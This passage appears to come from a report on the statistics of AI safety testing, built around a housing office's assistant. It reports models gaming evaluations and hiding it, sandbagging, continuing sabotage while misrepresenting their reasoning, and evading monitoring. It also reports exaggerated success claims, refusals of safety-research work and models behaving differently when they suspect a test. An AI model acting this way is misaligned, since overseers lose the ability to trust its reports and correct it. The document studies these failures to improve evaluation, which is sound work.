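The figures of 90, 10 and 85 percent are Kaur's illustrations, and no published attack is known to achieve them. The calculations for fixed lists also assume independent trials, one unchanging scoring rule and prompts that represent the use in question. A stricter scoring rule counts more replies as harmful, which raises the measured rate, so a smaller test is enough. Kaur says the conclusion about rare harms would change if someone found a method of adaptive testing that required effort to grow more slowly than the harm's rarity.

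### Estimating a rare failure directly

Several groups have recently found something close to such a method for the narrower problem of estimating how often the model's reply to a single prompt will be harmful.

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests to five small open models. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6 percent of the requests when they took only its most predictable reply, and at least one harmful answer to 74 percent when they sampled 10,000 replies per request. For Olmo-3-7B, the figure rose from 0.3 to 17.9 percent.

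An automated judge decided which replies were harmful, and with so many samples, even a very accurate judge can distort the result. If it wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 10,000, it would flag at least one reply to about 63 percent of requests even if every reply were harmless. Olmo's much lower figure suggests that false alarms don't explain most of Llama's figure, unless the judge is less accurate on Llama's replies.

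The experiment also shows that replies are easy to generate in large numbers. Angell and colleagues generated more than three million from each model, far above Kaur's limit of 100,000 trials, but these were repeated answers to 313 requests. Laboratories lack a supply of different, realistic requests and people to check the answers.

To avoid generating millions of replies, Angell and colleagues use *importance sampling*. They alter the model's internal activity to make harmful replies more common, then correct for the alteration:

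estimated harm rate = average of [harmful (1 or 0) × probability of the reply in the original model ÷ its probability in the altered model]

Suppose the altered model gives 50 harmful replies in 500 samples, and each of those replies is 1,000 times less likely in the original. Each counts as a thousandth of a failure, so the 50 replies add up to 0.05 failures, and the original's estimated failure rate is 0.05 ÷ 500, or one in 10,000. Ordinary sampling would take tens of thousands of replies to produce even a few such failures. In the experiments, the method matched ordinary estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

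Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, go further by retraining the altered model. For simple events with probabilities between one in ten million and one in a billion, such as a given word fragment appearing, their method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, with training included. On GPT-2, the smaller of their two models, the worst 5 percent of estimates for events this rare were typically off by a factor of about 16 or more. Such estimates are still useful if the alternative is to see no failures. The larger model had only about 2.6 billion parameters.

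Liu and colleagues leave the model unchanged. They pause many half-written replies, copy those that seem to be heading towards harm and drop some of the rest. They weight each reply so that the copying doesn't bias the final estimate.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) points out that underestimating a failure rate can hide a real failure, while overestimating it causes false alarms and wastes auditors' time. Importance sampling can miss one kind of harmful reply entirely if the altered model it samples from never produces that kind.

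These methods weaken Kaur's limit without removing it. They need access to the model's internals, and each estimate applies to one prompt. Angell and colleagues found that innocent rewording could change the harm rate by several orders of magnitude. They can use a set of tested requests to predict the average and worst rates on unseen ones, but only if those are of the same kind.

### Related prompts count for less

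The bound of 3/n assumes that each prompt gives the laboratory a new piece of information. Test authors often start with a few dozen templates and reword them, and a model that refuses one version will probably refuse the next. Statisticians correct for this with the *design effect*:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

effective sample size = n ÷ design effect

Here m is the average number of prompts in a group, and ρ measures how similar the results within a group are, from 0 (no more alike than results from different groups) to 1 (identical). Suppose the office's 500 requests consist of 50 templates with ten versions each, and ρ is 0.1. The design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9, so the 500 requests provide as much information as about 263 independent ones, and the upper bound on the harm rate rises from 0.6 to about 1.1 percent.

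The correction is approximate. Kaur recommends a beta-binomial model, which lets the harm rate vary from group to group and gives a bound of about 0.9 percent in this example. With either method, the laboratory should publish ρ or an upper limit for it. Almost no developer does this.

Repeated tries at the same prompt form groups too. Kaur cites Anthropic's report on Claude 2, in which the model gave a response worse than a standard refusal on four of 328 prompts (1.2 percent). Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but did not report how many of those were bad, which would be more useful to know because users receive individual responses.

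Test data often have several layers, with attempts grouped by question, questions by topic and topics by benchmark. Methods that ignore these layers tend to give overconfident results. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) presents a statistical framework from UK AISI that estimates all the layers together, so a low score on one reasoning benchmark also informs the estimate for another. The framework can therefore be used with fewer than 20 results per evaluation, which matters when one agent task can cost hundreds of dollars.

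The framework is Bayesian, so the laboratory has to state what failure rates it considered plausible before the test. That choice can change the result a lot when the test produces no failures. For 500 independent trials without a failure, two standard starting assumptions, both meant to be neutral, give 95 percent upper limits on the failure rate of 0.60 and 0.38 percent.

### These questions or all such questions

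A laboratory may want to know how well a model does on the questions in a benchmark, or how well it would do on the much larger set of questions like them. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) call the first *benchmark accuracy* and the second *generalized accuracy* in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST AI 800-3). The two estimates can be nearly the same and still need very different error bars.

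For benchmark accuracy, the only uncertainty comes from the model's inconsistency, and the laboratory can reduce it as far as it likes by repeating the questions. Generalized accuracy has a further source of uncertainty, because another set of questions might have been easier or harder. With n questions and k tries at each, the squared standard errors are approximately:

benchmark accuracy: W ÷ (n × k)

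generalized accuracy: (B + W ÷ k) ÷ n

W is the average variance between tries at the same question, and B is the variance between questions in the model's chance of success. More tries at each question shrink only the part that contains W, so the laboratory needs more questions to shrink the part that contains B.

Take again two models that each succeed 70 percent of the time, one with fixed failures and the other with random ones. A laboratory asks each model the same 200 questions ten times. For the model with fixed failures, benchmark accuracy is 70 percent with no uncertainty, but generalized accuracy is 70 percent give or take 6.4 points. For the model with random failures, both figures are 70 percent give or take two points.

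Keller and colleagues tested 22 leading models on GPQA-Diamond (hard science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (a multilingual knowledge test). They compared simple averages with generalised linear mixed models, which explain each right or wrong answer by the AI model's ability and the question's difficulty. According to NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, the usual simple error bars were much too wide for accuracy on the benchmark itself. They were valid for generalised accuracy, which covers a wider set of questions, but the mixed models often gave narrower error bars, though they required more assumptions about the data. Some pairs of AI models may differ significantly on the benchmark but not on the wider set, so a ranking can be correct for a published test but unproven for other questions.

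The analysis also found patterns that average scores don't show. The 22 models found GPQA-Diamond's chemistry questions especially hard, and the question writers' difficulty labels did little to predict which questions the models would miss. A group of models averaged roughly 83 percent on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one about reading simple tables and the other about whether arguments are logically valid. The models were more consistent on each question in the table task than in the logic task, but they varied more from question to question. More tries per question would therefore help more with the logic task, and more questions would help more with the table task.

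The finding of no disclosures covers only the 500 requests in the benchmark. The upper bound of 0.6 percent applies to a wider set of requests, and it assumes that the 500 are a random sample of that set. People usually write test items rather than sample them, so the wider set is hard to define and may have little in common with the housing office's own letters.

### Consistency across repeated tries

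In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) measured how consistently models answer questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. They wrote 136 groups of four closely related questions and asked 18 models each question six times.

The best five models answered 96 to 98 percent of questions correctly on a single try. Kelly and colleagues estimated from these results how often a model would answer all four questions in a group correctly four times each, or 16 correct answers in a row. This estimate averaged 85.8 percent for the same five models. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best, with 97.8 percent on a single try and 92.4 percent on the stricter measure. Claude Opus 5.5 trailed it by 6.6 points on a single try and 29.4 points on the stricter measure.

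If GPT-6.2 Astra's errors had been independent, it would have got all 16 right only about 70 percent of the time (0.978¹⁶). It did much better because its errors were mostly repeated failures on a few questions. Across the 18 models, roughly half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong all six times, and half from questions that it got wrong only some of the time. A safety test with one try per item will catch the first kind of failure but often miss the second. If a model discloses a record in one of every six tries at a request, a single try will miss it 83 percent of the time.

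In the study, the correlation ρ between results for questions in the same group was only 0.09 to 0.20 among the top 12 models. With groups of four, the design effect is between 1.27 and 1.6, so the 544 questions provide as much information as roughly 340 to 430 independent ones. Harmful replies may cluster more tightly than the wrong answers in this study, so a safety laboratory should measure its own ρ.

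Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had failed, so their error rates are probably higher than those for easy questions in general. The questions are not trivial for people either. People working without tools correctly answered about 91 percent of the original questions in the final set. The models' consistency also depended on how much computing they could use to reason before answering. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 67.6 percent on the stricter measure at its highest setting and 35.3 percent at a low one. If the office's vendor saves money by choosing a lower setting than the laboratory did, the laboratory's result may not apply.

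### An adversary who chooses the prompt

All these calculations assume that prompts arrive at random, but an attacker chooses them. Suppose that one random request in a million contains a phrase that makes the assistant disclose any file. No affordable benchmark would find the phrase, but an attacker who knows it can succeed 100 percent of the time, and so can anyone who reads the attacker's post about it.

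*Guardrails* are the filters, rules and training meant to block forbidden requests. Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at NIST, argues in *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every prompt. If this is right, a laboratory cannot close every such gap by adding guardrails. The journal *IEEE Security & Privacy* published the paper in May 2026.

The argument adapts Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem of 1931, which shows that a consistent, finite set of rules for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Vassilev assumes a policy that forbids certain prompts and a checker that accepts a statement about them only if it can verify a proof. There are infinitely many forbidden prompts, because anyone can lengthen one by adding a harmless sentence about the weather. The argument then follows a version of Gödel's result by the mathematician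 Gregory Chaitin:

1. Choose a large number n and consider the statement "every program that outputs this prompt is longer than n".
2. There are only finitely many programs of length n or less, and each outputs at most one prompt. The statement is therefore true of infinitely many forbidden prompts.
3. Write a program that searches through all prompts and all proofs until the checker accepts a proof of the statement for some forbidden prompt, and then outputs that prompt.
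4. This program is short, because the only part of it that grows with n is the number n itself, which takes about log₂ n bits to write down.
5. If the search succeeded, a program shorter than n would have output a prompt that no program that short can output. That is a contradiction, so the checker can never verify the statement, even where it is true.

Vassilev concludes that, whatever the policy, some adversarial prompts will get past it. A second version of the argument covers real models, which limit prompt length. The number of possible prompts is then finite, but far too large to test them all.

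The weak point is the step from the unprovable statement to a successful attack. The statement is about the length of computer programs, and a guardrail can block a prompt without any information about that. A guardrail that refused every prompt would let no forbidden one through, but it would be useless. The proof doesn't show that a *useful* guardrail must fail, because it doesn't connect the unprovable statement with the decision to block or allow a prompt. To support that claim, Vassilev relies on a more informal argument that language is ambiguous and attackers can hide a request in a poem, a role-play or a drawing made of keyboard characters. Vassilev also cites a large public competition in which attacks on AI agents succeeded almost every time, which is better evidence for the practical conclusion than the theorem is.

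So security work can't stop when a model passes its tests. According to NIST's announcement of the paper, Vassilev advises organisations to keep searching for new attacks, update their guardrails whenever they find one, and prepare to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. The aim is to make finding a new attack take more resources than attackers have.

The theorem doesn't give a failure rate, a method for constructing an attack or an estimate of how long finding one would take. Even if it holds in full, it applies equally to an assistant that a novice can fool and to one that withstands experts for years. Only testing can distinguish the two, and a targeted search by skilled attackers will do so better than 500 fixed requests.

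Vassilev also limits the result to systems that contain information a prompt could extract. The housing office can therefore avoid part of the problem by giving the assistant access only to the file the caseworker has open. A prompt might still extract that file, but not the other 10,000.

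## When a model performs differently under test

A bound on a harm rate assumes that the model behaved in the test as it would in use. This assumption can fail because the testers didn't bring out an ability the model has, because the model cheated to pass, or because it changed its behaviour in response to signs that it was being tested.

### Low scores from weak elicitation

Suppose the housing office wants to know whether the assistant could identify an unnamed claimant from an age, a street and an illness. A laboratory gives the model 100 such puzzles with a one-line prompt, and the model solves 10. The model may be bad at this, or it may have needed a better prompt, a search tool or more time. To find out which, the laboratory runs an elicitation experiment.

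The laboratory divides its puzzles into a development set and a held-out set. On the development set, it measures the score with the plain set-up, then changes one thing at a time, such as the instructions, the tools, the number of attempts or the computing allowance. In an invented example, a search tool raises the score from 10 to 35 percent, and a tenfold larger computing allowance raises it to 52. Once further changes stop helping, the laboratory runs the plain set-up and the best one on the held-out puzzles. It reports both scores and how many hours its staff spent looking for improvements.

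The laboratory needs held-out puzzles because the best score among many set-ups is often partly luck. If it tries 20 prompts on 50 puzzles, and the model would solve 30 percent on average with any of the prompts, the best prompt could easily score about 42 percent. On new puzzles, that prompt would score around 30 percent.

UK AISI published a protocol for elicitation experiments in July 2025. In 2026 it also studied *test-time compute*, the computing a model uses while working on a task. Evaluators usually cap this because long runs are expensive. Early in the year, UK AISI and the company Irregular found that evaluators need large token budgets to understand what recent models can do in cybersecurity. A later UK AISI study found that raising the cap changes how difficult the tasks are that agents can solve, and how fast the leading models appear to be improving. If newer models make better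 use of a large budget than older ones, a low cap will make progress look slower than it is.

By contrast, doubling the limit barely helped the two open models in the international network's 2025 cybersecurity exercise. A laboratory therefore can't use the point at which one model stops improving as the cap for the next.

Repeated attempts can also make success much more likely. If a model succeeds at a task in 5 percent of independent attempts, someone who can afford 50 has a 92 percent chance of at least one success, which is all an attacker needs if they can tell which attempt worked. The cap should therefore reflect what the people the government worries about could spend, rather than what the laboratory usually spends. To save money elsewhere, UK AISI has released optstop, a tool that stops a test early where the estimates are already precise or stable and keeps running it where they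 are uncertain.

### When a low score supports a claim of inability

A model that passes a test without cheating can do the task. A failure is harder to interpret, because it shows only that the model failed with the prompts, tools and resource limits used in that test.

A low score supports a claim that a model lacks an ability if the score stayed low as the laboratory put in more effort, and if the testers had at least as much skill and money as the people they were worried about. The same procedure should also bring out the ability in a positive control, a model known to have it. The laboratory has to rule out refusals and broken tools as causes of the failures. A low score from a single prompt doesn't support the claim, and neither does a score that was still rising when the model reached its computing limit.

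Even a well-supported claim that a model cannot do something should state the test's date and budget. The laboratory might write, "In October 2026, with a search tool and up to $500 of computing per puzzle, the model identified 3 of 100 claimants." The model might later identify more if somebody builds a better tool or, where its weights are public, trains it further.

Better prompts may not help if the model is sandbagging. According to the law firm CMS's summary, *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 found that models can sometimes underperform strategically when prompted to, but UK AISI had no evidence that they try to do so spontaneously. That is somewhat reassuring, although the institute's own auditing game suggested that current methods may not detect sandbagging reliably.

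### Scores raised by cheating

Cheating inflates a capability score. UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026) defines it as taking an action outside a task's scope or against its rules to reach a goal by a shortcut. Every model UK AISI checked tried to cheat on some of its cyber tasks without being prompted to. More capable models did not cheat consistently more or less often than weaker ones, and UK AISI concludes that the details of a model's training matter as well as its capability.

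An automated monitor read the transcripts and flagged attempts. The researchers tested it on cases they had found by hand and refined it to reduce false alarms. It can still miss attempts, so they treat its counts as a minimum.

Asking the models was not a good substitute, because they didn't consistently admit to cheating and described it as wrong less than half the time. Many also cheated without mentioning it in their written reasoning. In some cases a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then went ahead.

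UK AISI reviews transcripts by hand to keep cheating out of its published capability scores. As far as it knows, no model has cheated undetected in those results. It can't be certain, because an unnoticed cheat looks like an honest success.

Suppose a model passes 40 of 100 tasks, and reviewers find that it cheated on 10 of those 40. If the laboratory counts the 10 as failures, the score is 30 percent. If it drops them, the score is 30 out of 90, or 33 percent. Either figure could be wrong, because the model might have solved some of the 10 without cheating. If the reviewers caught every cheat, its score without cheating is between 30 and 40 percent. The laboratory can narrow the range by closing the loophole and running the 10 tasks again.

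An impossible task avoids this ambiguity, because any pass must involve cheating or a grading error. UK AISI once created such a task by accident when it misconfigured a cyber evaluation. The model tried so persistently to cheat that it set off a security alert. The attempt did no damage, but UK AISI says it could have succeeded against less secure infrastructure.

Checking for cheating takes time, and a government laboratory may have only a few weeks before a release. Cheating can also invalidate a result. According to UK AISI, cheating significantly affected an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol by METR, an independent testing organisation.

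### Voiced suspicion, unvoiced recognition and changed conduct

On 2 December 2026, UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported tests of unreleased models. In one test, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 percent of cases. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, gives the same figure.

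This leaves the laboratory with very few runs in which the model voiced no suspicion of a test, about 12 in every 300. Even if the model behaved perfectly in all 12, the 95 percent upper bound on its rate of bad behaviour in such runs would be 22 percent. The model may also have suspected a test in some of those runs without saying so. Still, its frequent suspicion doesn't show that it behaved well only because it suspected a test.

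*Voiced suspicion* is the easiest form of test recognition to measure, because the model writes it down. The housing assistant might note that a claimant called Jane Sample of 1 Example Street is probably invented, but this doesn't necessarily mean it has concluded that it is being tested. In an earlier study, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) found that models often mentioned a possible test and later reasoned confidently as if the situation were real.

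*Unvoiced recognition* leaves no trace in the text, so researchers have to look for it in the model's internal activity. A *change of conduct* is separate from recognition, because the assistant might recognise that Jane Sample is invented and still protect her record exactly as it would protect a real one.

*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines Anthropic's figures for Mythos 5.2. Anthropic used tools that read the model's internal activity, and a second model scored each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that test recognition seemed to have shaped a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43 percent of audit transcripts, compared with 36 percent for Opus 5.5. But cheema objects that Anthropic says little about whether those choices made the model's behaviour better or worse, or by how much. Without that information,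 a reader can't tell how far to discount a good result.

### UK AISI's sabotage tests

UK AISI has run two rounds of tests to find out whether models would sabotage safety research. It worries about this because AI companies already use models in that research, and a model that sabotaged it could make later models less safe without anyone noticing.

The first round, which Souly and colleagues describe, covered Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5. Each model worked as a research assistant inside an imaginary AI company, while another model played the users and produced the computer system's responses. The assistant might, for instance, have to write training examples that would make a model less inclined to preserve itself. It could refuse, do the work properly or quietly write poor examples.

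The researchers varied the purpose of the research, the type of work, whether the work would change the tested model, and whether the model worked alone. An automated grader flagged a few cases as sabotage, but people reviewed a sample and found only false alarms. Usually, the model had given a reasonable justification for doing something less than ideal. However, Sonnet 4.5 and the early Opus 4.5 often refused to help with safety research. A laboratory should record refusals separately, because a model that openly declines a task hasn't sabotaged it but also hasn't shown how it would do the work.

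For the second round, Kirk, Souly and colleagues tested four newer Claude models in 297 scenarios, having them complete whole tasks without human help. According to UK AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*, from April 2026, none of the models started to sabotage the work, and the two newest almost never refused it.

The researchers added a harder test, in which the model took over a task that earlier reasoning and actions had begun to sabotage. The model could report and correct the problem or continue the sabotage.

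| Model | Started sabotage | Actively continued sabotage |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | Never | 7% |
| Opus 4.7 (pre-release) | Never | 0% |
| Opus 4.6 | Never | 3% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | Never | 4% |

Mythos Preview was also much more likely to hide what it was doing. When the earlier history included reasoning about sabotage and the model continued it, its outputs misrepresented that reasoning in 65 percent of cases, compared with 5 to 8 percent for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. UK AISI doesn't know what caused the difference.

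The continuation test provides less direct evidence than the main test, because a model may rarely take over half-finished sabotage in real work. UK AISI argues that this could still happen when several models share a task. A model that continues sabotage might also be more likely to start it in situations the tests don't cover, but nobody has established that link.

In the main test, finding no sabotage in 297 trials would put an upper bound of about 1 percent on the sabotage rate if the trials were independent. The evidence is weaker than that because many scenarios share the same elements. The researchers also warn that a model might sabotage research only when it was confident it would escape detection, or when an untested trigger was present. All four models could reliably distinguish the scenarios from real use when asked to.

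### How weak the evidence becomes

The case against relying on good conduct in tests assumes that models can tell tests from real use and that they act differently when they can. If both are true, good conduct in a test is weak evidence of good conduct elsewhere.

There is plenty of evidence that models can recognise tests. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI asked GPT-5.2 to decide whether transcripts of its own behaviour came from tests. It labelled 99 to 100 percent of the transcripts from six kinds of conventional test as tests, but only about 5 percent of real conversations. An exam-style question or a request for a particular file was often enough for the model to identify a test. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reports that Chinese models went from almost no test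 recognition to nearly the American level within a few months.

These findings don't show that a model routinely checks whether it is being tested. In the same study, GPT-5.2 never wrote that it might be in an alignment evaluation during the coding and question-answering tests, but it did so in about 27 percent of runs in a set of tests for *scheming*, or covertly pursuing its own aims.

The second premise is less secure. The clearest support comes from a small experiment in peralice's *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026). On a task that invited cheating, Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 percent of runs. When a line at the start of the prompt said the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7 percent. The same line barely affected Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57 to 53 percent. The work took only a couple of days, and peralice calls it very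 tentative.

*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in similar real situations. All six did worse in the tests. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for did. Correct and incorrect descriptions of the purpose moved the results in opposite directions.

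The housing assistant could go wrong in the same way. If it thinks a test measures helpfulness, it may hand over a record it would protect in the office. If it thinks the test measures privacy, it may be more careful than usual. A laboratory that knows only that the model suspected it was being tested can't tell which way to adjust the result.

So the second premise is true of some models in some tests, but the change in behavior doesn't always make them look safer. How much a good result is worth depends on how often the model takes a scenario for a test and what it then does differently, and the laboratory can rarely measure either.

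Imagine a saboteur that ruins one task in ten when it believes the work is real, and none when it believes it is in a test. A laboratory runs 300 independent scenarios and sees no sabotage. If the laboratory started from even odds that the model was such a saboteur, it should end up here:

| Scenarios the saboteur takes for tests | Chance that it passes all 300 | Chance that the model is a saboteur after a clean result |
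|---|---|---|
| 0% | Almost zero | Almost zero |
| 90% | 5% | 5% |
| 95% | 22% | 18% |
| 99% | 74% | 43% |
| 100% | 100% | 50% |

A clean result is still good evidence if one scenario in ten fools the model, but if none does, the laboratory has learned nothing about this kind of saboteur. The 96 percent for Mythos 5.2 can't go directly into the first column, because a model can consider whether it is in a test without concluding that it is.

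Bad conduct in a test is more informative than good conduct. After the incident in UK AISI's laboratory, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, ran simulated versions of the original task. Mythos 5 frequently reasoned that its targets were simulated and gave invalid reasons for thinking so. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend treating such conduct as important evidence of a fault even if the model's reasoning describes the setting as simulated. Hsu and Arnesen's results suggest that the rate of such conduct in a test may not match the rate in use, but the test still shows that the model will act this way.

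Newer models behaved better, but it is unclear why. UK AISI (2026) published its findings on the same day as Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The two agreed that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model tested, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), but disagreed about whether the improvement came from better training or from test recognition. If the developer and a government laboratory can't agree on the cause, a buyer who sees only the score is unlikely to identify it.

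### More realistic tests

An obvious response is to make tests look more like real use. For the first round of sabotage tests, Souly and colleagues copied the tools and workflow of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. To check the resemblance, they took ordinary tasks their own staff had given Claude Code, reran them in the simulated environment, and asked models to identify the test transcript in each pair.

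The best model was right 62 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing, and most models did worse than guessing. The imitation worked much less well for sabotage scenarios because the models found the tasks themselves suspicious, such as a request to change a successor's values, which an assistant doesn't often receive.

A model's conduct in a test may still be representative if the same request would look equally suspicious in real work. But tests of high-stakes tasks that models don't yet do in practice can't be compared with real use. Greater realism has therefore been shown to work for ordinary coding tasks with the models of late 2025, but not for the tasks that matter most to a sabotage test.

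*The safe to dangerous shift is a fundamental problem*, a post on the Alignment Forum, argues that a laboratory cannot validate its measure of a test's realism without data from real deployment, which the realistic test was supposed to replace. This applies whether the laboratory measures realism by how seldom a model mentions a test or by signs of recognition in the model's internal activity.

Another option is to build tests from past failures. OpenAI did this after incidents with an internal model that worked on long tasks, and reports that improving the model's results on these tests led to safer behaviour in use. This is encouraging evidence that the tests measured something real, but they were based on failures that OpenAI already knew about.

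### Comparisons with recorded real use

Laboratories can also use real conversations instead of imitating them. Williams and colleagues take a conversation with an older model, remove its last reply and everything after it, and have a new model reply instead. The housing assistant's vendor could do this with caseworkers' requests from the previous month, after removing anything that identifies a claimant.

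The study covered about 1.3 million conversations, with identifying information removed, across four releases of GPT-5 models. GPT-5.2 classified replayed conversations as tests about as often as real ones (5.1 percent compared with 5.4 percent).

Williams and colleagues then used the method to predict how often GPT-5.4 would misbehave after release, in 20 categories. Among categories whose rate changed by at least half, it usually predicted correctly whether the rate would rise or fall. It got the direction right in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 for OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts. But many rates hardly changed between models, and overall the method was no more accurate than assuming that every rate would stay the same.

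Its worst error was to predict that GPT-5.4 would use its web browser as a calculator, while acting as if it had done a search, only 1.7 times per 100,000 turns. The real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the prediction. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the replay system and the live product, which OpenAI may be able to reduce.

Agents are harder to replay because their tools can change things, such as by editing a file or sending a message, and an agent's next step depends on the result. OpenAI had another model imitate the tools' responses. With access to the original files, earlier tool responses and other information, the imitating model did well enough that a model trying to pick out the real run was right only about half the time. OpenAI tested this on its own coding work, so an office with different software would need a similar check.

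Government laboratories have an additional problem because developers rarely share private conversations. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tried using WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, instead. For three recent GPT-5 models, the predicted rates of misbehaviour were off by a factor of about three on average. Errors were about 37 times larger for the six kinds of misbehaviour most closely tied to agents, because old chats contain few of the long tasks and tools that lead to those failures.

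Replay has been shown to give useful forecasts of fairly common faults in chat, but it is much less suited to rare ones. By the rule of three, replaying 100,000 conversations will reliably reveal a fault only if it occurs at least about three times in 100,000. And if the old conversations offered no opportunity for sabotage, replaying them won't show whether a model would take one.

### Studying model internals

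Researchers can interfere with the internal activity that represents a model's suspicion that it is being tested, rather than try to fool the model. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* quotes Anthropic's description of doing this in automated audits of a Claude model. Anthropic identified several patterns of activity connected with test recognition and suppressed them one at a time.

Suppressing one of the patterns made the model mention tests less often and moderately increased its misaligned behaviour. Suppressing the other patterns, or random ones used as controls, had much smaller effects. Even with the first pattern suppressed, the model misbehaved less than unaltered Claude Sonnet 4.5.

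Suppressing a model's recognition that it is being tested supports the second premise more directly than changing the prompt does, because the conversation stays the same. It also gives the laboratory a rough idea of how much worse the model might behave if it were less suspicious. But researchers can't be sure that they suppressed all of the recognition, or that they suppressed nothing else. A model that becomes slightly confused might also misbehave more. They would again need data from real use to find out whether the altered model resembles the model in real use.

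The method also requires access to the model's internals, so an outside laboratory can use it only if the developer grants that access or publishes the weights. Researchers have shown that it can reveal an effect of test recognition in at least one model, but not that it can reliably remove that effect.

### Monitoring after release

The last option is to watch what models do once people are using them. Zhang (2026, *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*) examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents and found severe cases of evading monitoring in around 2 percent of them and severe cases of exaggerating success in around 2 percent. At that rate, a company that runs 1,000 sessions a week could expect about 20 of each per week.

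Monitoring avoids most of the problem of artificial tests, and it can find faults that no tester thought of. But a fault may do harm before anyone notices it. The monitor also needs validation because, like any other grader, it makes errors. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that many monitoring techniques are new and that their limits are poorly understood.

Monitors may also become less effective. A monitor can check an agent's actions, its written reasoning or both, so it will miss more if the agent reveals less in either. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening, some faster than UK AISI had expected.

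Much of the housing office's monitoring can be simple. The office can log every file the assistant opens and have a reviewer compare a random sample of outgoing letters with those files. The reviewer can see a disclosed address in a letter whether or not the assistant wrote down its reasoning. A letter that subtly discourages a claimant from appealing would be harder to catch, because the reviewer would have to know what a fair letter would have said.

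## Carrying a result from one mission setting to another

The housing office's reviewer compares letters with files to gather evidence about one assistant in one office. A family-support office, or an army unit that has bought the same model, might want to rely on that evidence instead of paying for its own tests. How far either can rely on it depends on how closely its own arrangements resemble the housing office's.

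### What a test result describes

A test result describes a configuration that includes the model, the vendor's instructions, the tools the assistant can use, the data it reads, the people who use it, its authority to act, and the stakes. A change in any of these can make the old result misleading. If the office lets the assistant send letters instead of only drafting them, a disclosure that a caseworker would have caught goes directly to the landlord. Even the users' language affected the results in the international network's joint exercises.

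The same error rate may be acceptable in one setting but not in another because the stakes differ. An office might accept one wrong address in 1,000 appointment reminders, but not in 1,000 letters to people who have fled a violent partner.

Kaur argues that a harm rate depends on the elicitation procedure, the scoring rule, the threat model (who might misuse the system, and how) and how testers drew their sample, as well as on the model being tested. Testers can change any of these four and get a different rate from the same model. Safety reports often treat the rate as a property of the model alone.

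### Why a clean result sets no limit elsewhere

If a model handles n inputs drawn from the test mix without harm, the laboratory can put an upper bound on the share of inputs in that mix that lead to harm. Kaur points out that this puts no bound on the share in use, where the mix of inputs may be different. All the harm could come from one kind of input that almost never occurs in the test mix but makes up nearly all the inputs in use. The model would then probably pass the test but cause harm almost every time it was used.

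For the housing office, that kind of input is the caseworker's request for a letter with "the relevant background". None of the 500 requests from strangers resembles it, so testing on them would put no upper limit on disclosures in an office that handled only caseworkers' requests.

To carry the bound over, the laboratory needs an assumption that links the two mixes. The simplest is that no kind of input is more than c times as common in use as in the test. In that case:

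harm rate in use ≤ c × harm rate in the test

With c = 10, the bound of 0.6 percent from 500 clean trials becomes 6 percent. If the test left out any kind of input that occurs in use, no value of c is large enough, so there is no bound. The formula also holds only if the same input leads to the same behaviour in testing and in use. "Input" therefore has to mean everything the model receives, including the vendor's instructions and any files the search tool returns.

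The laboratory can provide a more useful link by reporting its results separately for each kind of request. Another office can then weight them by its own mix, as in this invented example:

| Who asks for information | Disclosure rate in the test | Share of requests, housing office | Share of requests, family-support office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strangers | 0.2% | 70% | 20% |
| Landlords | 1% | 20% | 10% |
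| Relatives | 4% | 10% | 70% |
| **Expected disclosure rate** | | **0.74%** | **2.94%** |

Both offices use the same assistant, but the family-support office should expect about four times the disclosure rate. The office couldn't have worked this out from a single overall score. The calculation assumes that relatives ask for similar things in both offices, so somebody should read a sample of requests from each before relying on it.

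### How far two benchmarks are from ordinary queries

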